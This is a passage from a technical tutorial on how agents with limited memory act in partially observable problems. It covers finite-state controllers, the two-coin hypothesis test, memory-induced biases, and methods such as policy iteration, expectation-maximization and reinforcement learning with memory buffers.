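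The results are good evidence that the choice of beliefs matters, since the first five competitors differ from RECAP only in that choice. They don't show that RECAP beats methods that search directly for a write rule and an action rule, because none of the six competitors does that. Kutay and colleagues also prove an upper bound on RECAP's loss, but it doesn't cover these tests because the controllers mixed in 2% of the uniform distribution. With that much mixing, the proof works only for discount factors below about 0.01, which would make the agent ignore almost everything after the current step.

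### Recent observations or a running summary

A window of recent observations is the simplest memory to build. It requires no model, and any error in it disappears after a few steps. But it keeps the most recent information, which may not be the most useful. Kutay and colleagues construct a problem in which a window loses reward but a running summary of the same size does not.

In the three-bit version, a packet has a hidden label, 0 or 1, and stays for up to seven steps before a new packet replaces it. At each step, the agent sees the packet's age and a reading of the label that is right more than half the time, then guesses the label. It can use its eight memory states to store the last three readings or to count the readings of 1 since the packet arrived.

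Suppose two packets have produced these seven readings:

- 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1
- 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1

The last four readings are the same, so an agent with a window of three and the current reading can't tell the packets apart. But the counts are one and four, and the best guess is 0 for the first packet and 1 for the second, unless label 1 is so rare that a majority of one reading is too little evidence for it. An agent that knows the packet's age and the count can do as well as one that remembers every reading, so D(3) is zero. Kutay and colleagues prove that an agent with the window always earns less, but they don't prove how much less.

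The count depends on the agent noticing each new packet, and in this problem the age always shows when one arrives. If the agent could miss a replacement, the count would stay wrong until the next one, whereas a window would soon contain only readings of the new packet.

### Telling two coins apart

In the packet problem, a finite memory is enough because each packet soon disappears. If the hidden fact never changes, an agent with full recall can keep learning indefinitely, but a finite memory limits how much it can learn. Hellman and Cover (1970) calculated this limit in *Learning with Finite Memory* for an agent deciding between two hypotheses.

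Suppose a coin lands heads with probability of either 0.6 or 0.4, and both are equally likely at the start. The agent sees an endless series of tosses. After each one it updates its memory, which has m states, and guesses which coin it is from the memory alone. The write rule has to stay the same over time. Hellman (1972), in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes*, gives a formula for the lowest possible long-run error when the hypotheses are equally likely, which for this coin becomes:

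lowest error = 1 / (1 + 1.5^(m − 1))

Heads is 1.5 times as likely with one coin as with the other. With two memory states, the lowest possible error is 0.40, which the agent can achieve by remembering only the last toss. With five states, it is about 0.165, however many tosses the agent sees. An agent that could count the heads in 23 tosses would do slightly better.

The requirement that the write rule stay the same matters because four states are enough to bring the error toward zero if the rule can change with time. Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz cite this earlier result by Cover in *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Deterministic Finite-Memory Decision Rules*. But an agent whose rule changes with time needs a clock, and a clock that runs forever needs unlimited memory, which Kutay and colleagues' definition of D(B) doesn't count.

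A small memory can also be worthless. If the agent initially believes one coin is four times as likely as the other, always guessing that coin gives an error of 0.2. By Hellman and Cover's more general formula, two memory states can't improve on this, because one toss is never enough to change the agent's guess. Three states reduce the error to 0.197.

### The best five-state memory

With equal starting odds, the best five-state memory arranges its states in a row. The agent moves up one state after heads and down one after tails, except that it leaves the top state after tails, or the bottom state after heads, only with a small probability. It guesses the 0.6 coin in the top two states and the 0.4 coin in the bottom two, and either guess will do in the middle. The table shows how the probability of leaving an end state affects the long-run error.

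| Chance of leaving an end state after a contrary toss | Long-run error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.275 |
| 0.1 | 0.186 |
| 0.01 | 0.167 |
| 0, starting in the middle | 0.308 |

If the coin is the 0.6 one, the agent spends about five times (1.5⁴) as long in the top state as in the bottom state. This ratio is the same for any leaving probability above zero. A lower probability helps because the agent then spends less time in the middle states, where its guesses are worse. But if the probability is zero, the agent stays forever at whichever end it reaches first, which takes a lead of only two tosses, so it can't recover from an early mistake. There is no best leaving probability, since a smaller positive one is always slightly better. Hellman and Cover show that in general no rule reaches the lowest error exactly, though some rules come as close as desired.

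This memory needs a source of randomness, and critics objected that a computer might need extra memory to generate random numbers. Hellman answered that the extra memory is small when measured in bits. For this coin, a deterministic eight-state counter that always moves when it can has an error of 0.165, the same as the best randomized memory with five states. More generally, he proved that for any given pair of hypotheses, a deterministic rule needs only a fixed number of extra bits to match a randomized one, no matter how large the memory is.

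But that number can be very large for some pairs. Hellman and Cover (1971), in *On Memory Saved by Randomization*, showed that for any memory size there are problems in which every deterministic rule with that much memory does little better than chance, while a randomized rule with two states is almost always right. Berg and colleagues found that the extra memory grows without limit as one of the coins gets closer to always landing heads.

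The coin example also shows how much an agent can lose by storing raw observations, which Berg and colleagues describe as a waste of memory. An agent that uses three bits to store the last three tosses and guesses from the majority has an error of 0.352. The deterministic counter uses the same three bits and has less than half that error. A randomized rule with eight states can reduce the error to about 0.055.

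### Biases from a small memory

An agent that ignores most contrary evidence appears irrational to an observer who doesn't know about its memory limit. Wilson (2014), in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, argues that an optimal memory of this kind could explain several familiar biases. In her model, an agent receives a series of signals about which of two states of the world is true. The series has a fixed chance of ending in each period, and the agent then has to choose an action. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Wilson (2003) showed that when the agent expects a long series, the best memory works like the five-state one above. It produces the following biases:

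- **First impressions.** An agent with three states starts in the middle, and a single signal takes it to one end. It may then ignore many opposing signals. Over a long series the bias reverses, and the agent gives too much weight to the latest signals.
- **Polarization.** Two agents have four states each. One starts in state 2 and the other in state 3, and both see one low signal followed by two high ones. The first agent drops to state 1 and probably stays there. The second drops to state 2 and then climbs to state 4. Each is now more convinced of its original view, although both saw the same evidence.
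- **Overconfidence and underconfidence.** An agent that uses five states for the coin is about 83% sure whenever it is in an end state. It can get there after two heads, when Bayes' rule would make it only 69% sure. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, Bayes' rule would make it more than 99.9% sure, but the agent can still be no more than 83% sure.

Wilson compares the second case with a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment read the same studies and each group became more convinced of its own view. In the model, a well-designed small memory can produce this pattern, but the participants in the experiment may have become polarized for other reasons, such as distrusting studies that contradicted them.

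The predicted biases also depend on how the model limits memory. Jehiel and Steiner (2021) let agents receive as many signals as they like but remember only a few when they make a decision. These agents also show confirmation bias, and they give too much weight to rare events. *Optimally Imprecise Memory and Biased Forecasts* (Azeredo da Silveira, Sung and Woodford, 2020) limits how much information memory can carry instead of how many states it has. Its agents give too much weight to recent news, and their forecasts remain biased however long they observe. Evidence of one such bias therefore can't establish which limit people have, or whether memory is the cause at all.

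### When spare memory helps the search

So far, V(B) has been the value of the best policy with a given memory, but an algorithm may not find that policy. In *My Brain is Full*, Lusena, Li and colleagues (1999) tested three search methods on ten POMDPs that end after a fixed number of steps. Local search starts with a random policy and makes one improvement at a time until no single change helps. Simulated annealing also accepts some random changes early on. A genetic algorithm combines and mutates a population of policies.

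More memory can raise the value of the best policy only until the agent has as much as it needs. In a test problem called McCallum's maze, the best policy has a value of 7.63 with one memory state and 11.27 with two. Further states don't raise the value, but they make the best policy easier to find. The table shows how often each method found it in 100 runs.

| Memory states | Local search | Simulated annealing | Genetic algorithm |
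|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34% | 72% | 36% |
| 3 | 57% | 87% | 30% |
| 4 | 63% | 90% | 32% |

Lusena and colleagues suggest that extra memory gives the search more ways to escape a policy that no single change can improve, like the one in the umbrella problem. The search can alter the rules for a memory state that the agent doesn't currently use without making the policy worse, which can make it easier to change the write rule and the action rule together.

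They report that the effect was consistent across all their problems and methods, but their figures don't support this. The genetic algorithm did slightly worse with more memory in McCallum's maze. In another maze, local search found the best policy in at most 7% of runs at every memory size from two to seven states.

Spare memory also makes the search larger. With four actions and five observations, there are about a billion deterministic policies with two memory states and about 10²⁴ with four. A designer with enough computing power can search with extra states and then remove any that the final policy doesn't need. The designer should also run the search several times at each size before comparing sizes. In McCallum's maze, a single run of local search may well fail with two states and succeed with three, which makes the third state look valuable even though two are enough.

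### Choosing a size when memory has a price

If each bit carries a penalty c, the best size B maximizes V(B) − cB. The penalty has to be in the same units as the total reward. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty of 0.1 per bit at every step adds up to 1 per bit, so c = 1.

The usual rule is to add memory as long as its marginal value exceeds the amount deducted for it. This works if each addition is worth less than the one before, as with the evenly matched coins. If a correct guess is worth 1, the second, third, fourth and fifth memory states add 0.100, 0.092, 0.079 and 0.064. If 0.07 is deducted for each state, the agent should have four states.

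On the ring, however, each bit is worth more than the one before. The four bits add 0.45, 0.9, 1.8 and 3.6. With a penalty of 1 per bit, a designer who considers one bit at a time will stop at zero, because the first bit adds only 0.45. But four bits together add 6.75, which exceeds their total penalty of 4. The best choice is to use all four bits if the penalty per bit is below about 1.69 and none if it is above that.

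A safer rule is to stop once D(B) is below the price of one more bit, because no amount of extra memory can add more than D(B). On the ring with no memory, D(0) is 6.75, so at a price of 1 per bit the designer should keep considering larger memories even though the first bit adds less than 1.

The same problem arises when the designer chooses between memory nodes. The pig breeder's first test result, for instance, was worth remembering only together with the second. On the ring, the designer could use a separate node for each binary digit of the position. The node for the second-lowest digit is worth at most 0.45 on its own, because the agent can't always update it correctly without knowing when to carry from the lowest digit. If the agent also stores the lowest digit, the second-lowest adds 0.9.

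With only a few candidate nodes, the designer can check every combination and find the best write and action rules for each. Ten nodes give 1,024 combinations. With more nodes, the designer can start with none and add them one at a time, or start with all of them and remove them one at a time, but either method can end with the wrong set. On the ring, with a penalty of 1 per bit, adding nodes stops too early. With a penalty of 2, removing nodes keeps all four, because removing any one loses at least 3.6, even though the four together incur a penalty of 8 and add only 6.75. The designer should therefore try both methods and compare the results with some intermediate combinations, including pairs of nodes that seem worthless separately.

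## How to compute the write rule and the action rule when the model is known

After choosing the number of memory states, the designer must fill in two tables, one for writing and one for acting. If the designer knows the transition probabilities, the observation probabilities and the rewards, a computer can score any pair of tables exactly without running the agent. Finding a good pair is hard because the value of each table depends on the other.

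### Scoring a controller

*Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers* (Simão, Suilen and Jansen, 2023) defines a finite-state controller by its memory states, a starting state, an action rule and a write rule. The action rule can be random, but the write rule is deterministic. Many methods, and the equations below, also allow random writes.

The agent never sees the hidden state s, but the designer can work out what the controller would earn in each one. Let V(m, s) be the expected discounted reward from now on when the memory state is m and the hidden state is s. If each observation depends only on the current hidden state, then:

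V(m, s) = Σ P(o | s) · act(a | m, o) · [R(s, a) + γ · Next]

Next = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · write(m′ | m, o, a) · V(m′, s′)

The first sum runs over observations o and actions a, and the second over next hidden states s′ and next memory states m′. R(s, a) is the immediate reward, and γ is the discount factor.

There is one equation for each pair of m and s, so four memory states and 100 hidden states give 400 equations. When both tables are fixed, the equations are linear in V, and they have a unique solution if the discount factor is below one. The controller's score is the average of V over the possible initial hidden states, with the memory in its starting state.

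### The corridor task

Suppose an agent sees a signal, either "left" or "right" with equal probability. It then walks one step along a corridor, where it sees only walls, and reaches a junction. Turning in the signaled direction earns a reward of 1, and turning the other way earns 0. The task ends after the turn, so rewards need no discounting.

The agent has one bit, which starts at 0. It writes 0 after a left signal and 1 after a right signal, keeps the bit unchanged in the corridor, and turns left at the junction if the bit is 0 and right if it is 1. There are three positions and two correct directions, which makes six hidden states and twelve equations. They are easy to solve backwards from the junction:

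| Position | Correct turn | Value if the bit is 0 | Value if the bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | Left | 1 | 0 |
| Junction | Right | 0 | 1 |
| Corridor | Left | 1 | 0 |
| Corridor | Right | 0 | 1 |
| Start | Left | 1 | 1 |
| Start | Right | 1 | 1 |

At the start, the old bit doesn't matter because the agent is about to overwrite it. The controller's score is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1.

Without memory, the agent sees the same junction after either signal. If it turns right with probability q, its score is ½ × (1 − q) + ½ × q, which is 0.5 for every q. One bit of memory therefore adds 0.5 to the score in this task, which is the most any memory could add.

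### Why a search can stall

The same calculation works for rules that are random or badly chosen. Let w be the probability of writing 1 after a right signal minus the probability of writing 1 after a left signal. Let r be the probability of turning right when the bit is 1 minus the probability of turning right when it is 0. If the bit stays unchanged in the corridor, the score is:

score = ½ + ½ · w · r

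If the agent never reads its memory, r is zero, and no change to the write rule can raise the score. If it writes the same thing after both signals, w is zero, and no change to the action rule can raise it. When both are zero, a search that improves one rule at a time stays at 0.5. The same thing happens in the umbrella and pig problems.

In a longer corridor, the agent also has to preserve the bit. If each step flips it with probability 0.1, the product w · r is multiplied by 0.8 at each step. After ten steps, even perfect writing and reading give a score of only 0.55. If a search starts with an unreliable rule for keeping the bit, improving the rules for writing and reading it therefore raises the score very little.

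When the rules are deterministic and the bit stays unchanged in the corridor, only four table entries matter, which set the bit to write after each signal and the way to turn for each bit value. Of the 16 possible controllers, two always succeed, two always fail, and twelve score 0.5. In eight of those twelve, changing one entry gives a perfect score. In the other four, the agent writes the same bit after both signals and turns the same way for both bit values, so no single change improves the score.

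There are three common remedies:

- **Random starts.** A search that changes one entry at a time gets stuck from a quarter of random starting points. The chance that ten independent starts all get stuck is about one in a million.
- **Joint updates.** In each of the four stuck controllers, changing one write entry and one action entry together can give a perfect score. But a controller with 100 entries of each kind has 10,000 such pairs to try.
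- **Extra memory states.** With three memory states, the chance of a stuck start falls from 1/4 to 1/12, and with four it falls to 1/32. A spare state is more likely to turn the other way already, so the agent only has to start writing it.

The last remedy is consistent with Lusena and colleagues' finding that spare memory helped local search in McCallum's maze. None of the three remedies is certain to work on a larger problem, where many entries may have to change together.

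### Growing a controller by policy iteration

Another way around the trap is to add a memory state because it would be useful in some situation, even if the current controller never uses it. Hansen (2013), in *Solving POMDPs by Searching in Policy Space*, a paper first published in 1998, does this with policy iteration. In his version, each memory state has a fixed action, and the observation that follows determines the next memory state. The algorithm repeats four steps:

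1. Solve the linear equations for the current controller.
2. Find every one-step plan that is best for some belief. A plan consists of an action and, for each observation that may follow, one of the existing memory states to move to.
3. Compare each plan with the existing memory states. If it matches one, keep that state. If it is at least as good as an existing state in every hidden state, replace that state with it. Otherwise, add it as a new memory state.
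4. Remove any old memory state that matches no plan, unless a remaining state still leads to it.

Suppose the controller for the corridor starts with a single memory state that always turns left. The first round adds a state that turns right, because that is the best plan for an agent that believes right is correct, but nothing leads to this state yet. The next round can add a state that walks forward and then moves to the right-turning state, and a later round can make the signal for right lead into that chain. The search works backwards from the junction, and each plan sets an action and the next memory states together.

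Hansen proves that each round of policy iteration makes the controller better for some belief and worse for none, unless the controller is already optimal. The algorithm gets within any chosen distance of the best possible value after finitely many rounds. In his tests, it was usually much faster than value iteration, the standard method at the time, which improves value estimates without keeping an explicit controller. On an aircraft identification problem, value iteration took about 17 hours to guarantee a value within 10 of the optimum, while policy iteration took 13 minutes.

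To get this guarantee, the designer has to give up fixing the memory size in advance. One round can add as many new states as there are plans. With four actions, ten memory states and five observations, that is up to 4 × 10⁵, or 400,000, although most plans are never the best. On some of Hansen's test problems, the controller grew to several hundred memory states and still wasn't optimal. The second step was too slow for problems with more than about 10 or 15 hidden states, actions or observations. Policy iteration therefore suits small problems in which a guarantee matters more than a small memory.

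### Improving a controller of fixed size

Poupart and Boutilier, in *Bounded Finite State Controllers*, keep the number of memory states fixed and improve one at a time, leaving the others unchanged. For each memory state, a linear program searches for a probability distribution over actions and next memory states that maximizes ε, the smallest increase in that memory state's value across all hidden states. If ε is positive, the algorithm adopts the new distribution and solves the value equations again before moving to the next memory state.

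Because the requirement covers every hidden state, the method can reject a change that would help the agent. Suppose the action rule is to turn left at the junction in both memory states, and the agent never uses the second state. Changing the rule to turn right in the second state would gain 1 when right is correct but lose 1 when left is correct. The linear program rejects this change, even though the loss would never occur if the agent wrote the second state only after a right signal.

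When no memory state can be improved, the solution of each state's linear program also gives a belief at which that state is stuck. Poupart and Boutilier search the beliefs reachable in one step from these for one where a new plan would do better than the current controller, and add a memory state that follows that plan. If no such belief exists, the controller is already optimal at the beliefs where it was stuck.

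The full method consistently found the best policy on two test problems, while gradient ascent did not. The first was Heaven-and-Hell, a task in which the agent needs a signal to know which way to turn. The second was a program that asks a user about preferences. Each question carries a penalty, and one answer may be of little use without the others, so a search that makes small changes may end at a policy that asks nothing.

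Without the step that adds states, however, their method can get stuck in more places than gradient ascent. The method suits problems that are too large for Hansen's algorithm and where the designer can let the memory grow a little. Adding memory states also makes the linear programs larger, although Hansen (2012), in *Sparse Stochastic Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs*, observes that most of the probabilities they produce are usually zero.

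### Following the gradient

Gradient ascent changes every table entry at once, each in proportion to how much a small change in it would raise the score. Meuleau, Kim and colleagues (2013), in *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies*, first published in 1999, calculate these slopes exactly from the value equations. In matrix form, the equations are V = C + γTV, where C holds the expected immediate rewards and T the transition probabilities between pairs of memory state and hidden state. For any table entry x:

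∂V/∂x = (I − γT)⁻¹ · (∂C/∂x + γ · ∂T/∂x · V)

The second factor is the immediate effect of changing x, and the first adds up that effect over all future visits. After each step, the algorithm adjusts the entries so they remain valid probabilities.

In the corridor, the slope for each write entry is proportional to r, and the slope for each action entry is proportional to w. If every entry starts at 0.5, r and w are both zero, so every slope is zero and the search never moves. Meuleau and colleagues mention the same problem in a footnote, calling a controller with uniform probabilities a "very unstable" local optimum. They avoided it in their tests by fixing the starting memory state. This doesn't help in the corridor, where the slopes are zero even though the agent's bit already starts at 0. A random start almost always gives nonzero slopes, but progress is slow at first if r and w are small.

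Amato, Bernstein and Zilberstein applied nonlinear programming to controllers. A general-purpose solver finds the table entries and the values V(m, s) together, with the value equations as constraints. It maximizes the value at the starting belief, so unlike Poupart and Boutilier's linear programs, it can allow a lower value in situations that the agent never reaches. But the constraints multiply unknowns together, so the problem can have several local maxima, and a standard solver may stop at a poor one.

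*Hierarchical POMDP Controller Optimization by Likelihood Maximization* (Toussaint, Charlin and Poupart, 2012; first published in 2008) provides some indirect evidence on how such solvers perform. It compares expectation-maximization with earlier optimization methods, including a general nonlinear solver, on controllers with two levels of memory. On three small problems, the earlier methods reached about the same values with fewer memory states. Toussaint and colleagues report that these methods ran out of computer memory on three other problems. Nonlinear programming therefore suits a designer who knows the starting belief, wants a very small controller and has a problem of modest size. Gradient ascent needs less machinery, but the designer has to choose a step size.

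### Exhaustive search and guarantees

All of these fixed-size methods can stop at a controller that isn't the best of its size. Meuleau and colleagues also describe a search that always finds the best one, provided the rules are deterministic. It fills in the tables one entry at a time and calculates an upper bound on the score of each partly filled controller by assuming the agent can see the hidden state when it chooses the remaining entries. If the bound is below the score of a complete controller already found, the search discards every completion of the partial one.

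In the corridor, a partial controller that turns left for both values of the bit has an upper bound of 0.5, because even an agent that sees everything can't use a memory it never reads. Once the search has found the perfect controller, it can discard every controller of this kind without trying any write rules. Meuleau and colleagues fill in the action entries first because the bound doesn't fall below the value of full visibility until some actions are fixed.

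This method clearly outperformed gradient ascent in tests on a delivery task in which the agent needs one bit of memory to record whether it is loaded. It also took under six hours to find the best controller with four memory states for a maze with almost 1,000 hidden states. Its running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of hidden states, but it can grow exponentially with the number of table entries, since finding the best deterministic controller of a given size is NP-hard. Exhaustive search suits large worlds with few observations in which a simple policy works well.

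Recent work combines such searches with probabilistic model checking, which calculates whether a controller meets a stated requirement, such as reaching a goal with probability at least 0.95. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025) first makes memory part of the world by copying each hidden state once for every memory state. With two memory states, the corridor's six hidden states would become twelve. The remaining problem is to choose a fixed action for each observation in the enlarged world. This problem is NP-complete but always solvable in principle.

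*Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from a planner that samples possible futures. An automata-learning algorithm builds a finite-state controller from the planner's choices, and a model checker verifies it. The method can give a formal guarantee if a finite-state controller can reproduce the planner's policy. The paper reports that the method solved some safety problems that remained difficult for existing formal tools. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly extracts a controller from a trained neural network, because the network's own value is hard to calculate exactly.

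These methods suit applications in which failure would be serious and the designer trusts the model. A guarantee applies only to the controller's performance in the model, so it may not hold if the model is wrong. It also doesn't show that the memory is large enough for the best possible performance. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) points out that performance can depend heavily on the chosen memory size and that no algorithm can determine the minimum size for every problem. A lower bound like that of Kutay and colleagues can at least show that some sizes are too small.

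### Expectation-maximization

Expectation-maximization (EM) treats planning as statistical inference. It rescales each reward to lie between 0 and 1 and treats the result as the probability of a "success". It then estimates what the agent probably wrote and did, given that it succeeded, and makes those choices more likely.

Wu and colleagues apply this to the diagrams they produce by replacing no-forgetting arrows with memory nodes. Let U stand for the parents of a memory node Q, and let Sₜ be success at the t-th reward node. The new probability of writing memory state q when the parents have the values u is:

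write′(q | u) = Σₜ P(Sₜ, Q = q, U = u) / Σₜ P(Sₜ, U = u)

The probabilities on the right come from the current tables. The update for a decision node has the same form, with the action in place of the memory state. The algorithm updates all the tables, recalculates the probabilities and repeats until the tables stop changing. The expected utility never falls from one round to the next, and there is no step size to choose.

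In the corridor there is only one reward, so the new probability of writing 1 after a right signal is simply the probability that the agent wrote 1, given a right signal and a correct turn. Suppose the agent at first writes at random, but turns right with probability 0.6 when the bit is 1 and 0.4 when it is 0:

| Round | Chance of writing 1 after a right signal | Chance of turning right when the bit is 1 | Score |
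|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

The probabilities for the left signal and for a bit of 0 mirror these. The write rule can improve as long as the agent's turns depend even slightly on the bit, and each rule then strengthens the other. But if the agent also turned at random at first, its success would reveal nothing about what it wrote, so every entry would stay at 0.5.

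EM also can't raise a probability that starts at zero, because each update multiplies the old value by some factor. The designer should therefore give every choice some initial probability. Toussaint and colleagues start from partly random tables and add a little noise to each update to help keep the search from getting stuck. On a taxi task, one of their harder problems, ten runs averaged −9, but the best reached 2.25, close to the 2.53 of a leading planner that doesn't limit memory in this way. A designer who ran EM only once would probably have concluded that the controller was too small.

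### What two memory states achieved in larger diagrams

EM suits large diagrams because it only needs probabilities that standard inference software can calculate. The software groups the variables into clusters, and each variable must share a cluster with all its parents. Memory nodes keep the clusters small, whereas under the no-forgetting assumption the last decision has so many parents that its cluster becomes enormous.

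Wu and colleagues tested this on random diagrams with 40 or 60 chance nodes, six reward nodes and four to 13 decisions. They gave each memory node two states and compared EM with an exact algorithm that used full recall. The table shows some of their results for 40 chance nodes, averaged over ten diagrams for each number of decisions.

| Decisions | Exact algorithm | EM with two states | Utility lost by EM |
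|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.1 seconds, 5 MB | 0.2 seconds, 7 MB | Under 1% |
| 6 | 24 seconds, 12 MB | 0.4 seconds, 11 MB | 1.0% |
| 8 | 264 seconds, 227 MB | 1.3 seconds, 31 MB | 1.6% |
| 9 | Out of memory | 2.4 seconds, 111 MB | Unknown |
| 13 | Out of memory | 5.6 seconds, 207 MB | Unknown |

They also converted two existing Bayesian networks into decision problems with 13 to 18 decisions. The exact algorithm could solve these problems, partly because many had a simple tree structure. EM again lost about 1%, and at most 1.5%.

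The savings in time and computer memory are clear, but the small losses are weaker evidence that the memory nodes worked well, because Wu and colleagues don't report how much an agent with no memory nodes would have lost. Such an agent would still see its newest observations and its last action, which may be enough in many random diagrams. By the same measure, the pig breeder who keeps no records loses only 0.3%. The experiment also can't show whether the loss in the random diagrams stays near 1% beyond eight decisions, because there are no exact results to compare with past that point.

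### Which histories can share a memory state

Wu and colleagues also built a problem in which memory is essential. A hidden event takes one of 50 equally likely values, and the agent later chooses one of 50 actions, seeing only its memory node. For each value, one randomly selected action earns 1 and the others earn 0. EM reached an expected utility of 0.25 with four memory states and 0.74 with 26. Adding more states made almost no difference.

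An agent with four memory states can take at most four different actions. If every value required its own action, the agent could be right for only four of the 50 values, which would limit its utility to 0.08. With 26 states, the limit would be 0.52. The results exceed both limits because some values happen to require the same action, and the agent can store those values as one memory state without losing utility.

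If each winning action was drawn independently at random, about 32 different actions would win for at least one value, so about 32 memory states would be enough for a utility of 1. The four most useful states would give about 0.25, which EM achieved, but the best 26 would give about 0.88, and EM reached only 0.74. The leveling off at 26 states therefore reflects the search more than the memory. Wu and colleagues blame local optima for EM falling short of 1 even with 50 states.

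In this problem the agent acts only once, so only that action has to match. In a longer task, later actions have to match too. For example, the corridor agent walks forward next after either signal. If it merged the two histories for that reason, it would reach the junction without the information it needs to choose a turn.

Simão and colleagues use a stricter condition that doesn't depend on knowing the best plan. Like the condition for an information state, it concerns rewards and what comes next. Two histories belong in the same group only if every action has the same expected reward after both, and the same probability of leading to each group at the next step. If there are finitely many groups, a controller can identify the current group from its memory state and latest observation, and still act optimally.

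This condition can require more memory than the best plan needs. It separates a pig that tested positive twice from one that tested positive only the second time, because the first is more likely to be sick, even though the breeder can use the same chalk mark for both. A designer can safely merge histories that meet this stricter condition before choosing an action rule. Merging the two pigs' histories, however, is safe only because the breeder already knows that the best treatment is the same for both.

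## How to learn what to store by trial and error

The methods in the previous section need the transition and observation probabilities. An agent that doesn't have them can still use reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions, observes the rewards, and repeats the choices that led to high reward. A standard reinforcement learner chooses actions based only on its current observation, so it has no memory. But if storing something is one of its actions, and the stored contents are part of its next observation, the same algorithm can learn the write rule and the action rule together.

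### Turning storage into an action

*Learning Policies with External Memory* (Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, 1999) gives a learner a few external bits that it can set and clear. The paper compares this to putting a book by the door to remember to take it to work. The agent changes what it will see later, and then only has to respond to what it sees.

In the load-unload problem, a cart drives along a corridor from an unloading station to a loading station and back, and earns a reward when it returns with a load. It can't see whether it is loaded, and the places between the stations all look alike. The cart can solve the problem with one bit of memory, which it sets at the unloading station and clears at the loading station. It drives right while the bit is set and left while the bit is clear.

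A designer can add memory bits in two ways. The first is to give the agent separate memory actions, so that each change to a bit takes a time step. The second is to have the agent choose an ordinary action and new contents for all the bits together. This takes no extra time, but L bits multiply the number of actions by 2^L, so an agent with four moves and five bits has 128 combined actions to try.

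### Four kinds of memory

Free bits worked in small problems but did not scale well. In *The Act of Remembering*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) argue that the type of memory was the problem. They compare free bits with three kinds of buffer. The table gives the sizes for three slots or three bits in a problem with eight observations and four ordinary actions.

| Memory | What the agent decides | Memory states | Combined actions |
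|---|---|---|---|
| Window of recent observations | Nothing | 729 | 4 |
| Buffer of selected observations | Whether to push the current observation | 729 | 8 |
| Buffer of selected observation-action pairs | Whether to push the current pair | 35,937 | 8 |
| Free bits | The value of every bit | 8 | 32 |

When a buffer is full, each push removes the oldest entry. Free bits have by far the fewest states, but they were the hardest to learn to use.

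One test was a small grid where the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a cookie. A hidden force turns 90% of its upward moves into downward ones until it presses a button. One bit of memory is enough to record whether the force is off, but neither of two standard learners could reliably use it. Both did better when the bit was replaced with a slot that could hold one selected observation. With the bit, an agent can record "off" without having pressed the button, which the slot prevents because it can store only something the agent has seen.

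### The recall task

Toro Icarte and colleagues use a task in which every observation is the same to explain why a false record is tempting. The agent has three actions, and an episode lasts three steps. The agent earns a reward of 1 if it takes actions 1, 2 and 3 in that order, and 0 otherwise.

One slot for an observation-action pair is enough for an optimal policy. The agent takes action 1 when the slot is empty, action 2 when it holds action 1, and action 3 when it holds action 2, pushing the latest pair into the slot each time. This policy is memoryless in the enlarged problem because it depends only on what the agent currently sees, including the slot.

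But the enlarged problem is not a Markov decision process, in which the current observation and action predict the reward and the next observation just as well as the whole history would. If the slot holds 2 and the agent takes action 3, it earns a reward of 1 if it began the episode with action 1, but nothing if it began with action 2. The 2 in the slot shows that the agent took action 1 and then action 2 only as long as the agent follows its plan. To act optimally, the agent only has to distinguish the situations that its plan can produce, whereas in a Markov decision process it would have to distinguish every situation it could get into.

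The difference matters to a learner that bootstraps, meaning that it estimates the value of an action from its own estimate of what comes next. One-step Q-learning, a standard method of this kind, adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the best next action. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the optimal policy in place, it arrives at these values for the first step:

| First action, pushed into the slot | True value | One-step estimate |
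|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.90 |

The learner has seen action 3 earn a reward of 1 when the slot holds 2. If it starts with action 2, the slot also holds 2, so it expects the same reward one step sooner. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this a non-Markovian shortcut. The learner switches to starting with action 2 and earns nothing. Its estimate for that start then falls below its estimate for starting with action 1, which is still 0.81, so it switches back. Exploration later makes the shortcut look good again, and the cycle repeats. In their experiment, Q-learning kept switching between the optimal policy and one that earned zero.

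Two free bits also give the agent four memory states, but they allow more shortcuts. At the first step, the agent can combine any of the three actions with writing the code for "2 just happened", so three options, rather than one, look better than the correct choice. Q-learning was even less stable with the bits.

Two changes can weaken the shortcuts. The first is to add up the actual rewards over many steps before relying on an estimate. In the recall task, the three-step total for starting with action 2 is always zero. Longer totals vary more between episodes, so the learner needs more data. The second is to give the agent a larger buffer. With two slots, it would see "2" after the wrong start and "1, 2" after the right one. Both changes helped in the cookie grid. A learner that added up 20 steps of rewards did far better than one that added up five, and the five-step learner did better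 with two slots than with one.

### When accurate values are not enough

Accurate values still don't guarantee a good policy. Toro Icarte and colleagues give a two-step task with four actions, numbered 0 to 3, in which the best sequence is 0 then 2, for a reward of 1. Action 2 earns −0.5 if it follows action 1, and −5 if it follows action 2 or 3. At first the agent acts and writes to memory at random, so its memory bits carry no information about its first action. Action 2 at the second step is then worth −2.375 on average, while action 3 is worth 0.5625. The agent therefore learns to take action 3 second. The best first action before action 3 is action 1, which gives a reward of 0.75.

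They prove that a learner that starts from uniformly random choices and improves its policy in small steps ends up there however many bits of memory it has, even if it knows every value exactly. The proof assumes that the learner breaks ties between equally good writes in a fixed way. This is the same trap as in the corridor, except that spare memory doesn't help here.

A buffer with one slot for an observation-action pair found the best sequence in the simulation, because whatever it stores is true. In a variant of the three-step recall task, however, the same buffer got stuck, and only a larger one found the optimum.

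### Results with neural networks

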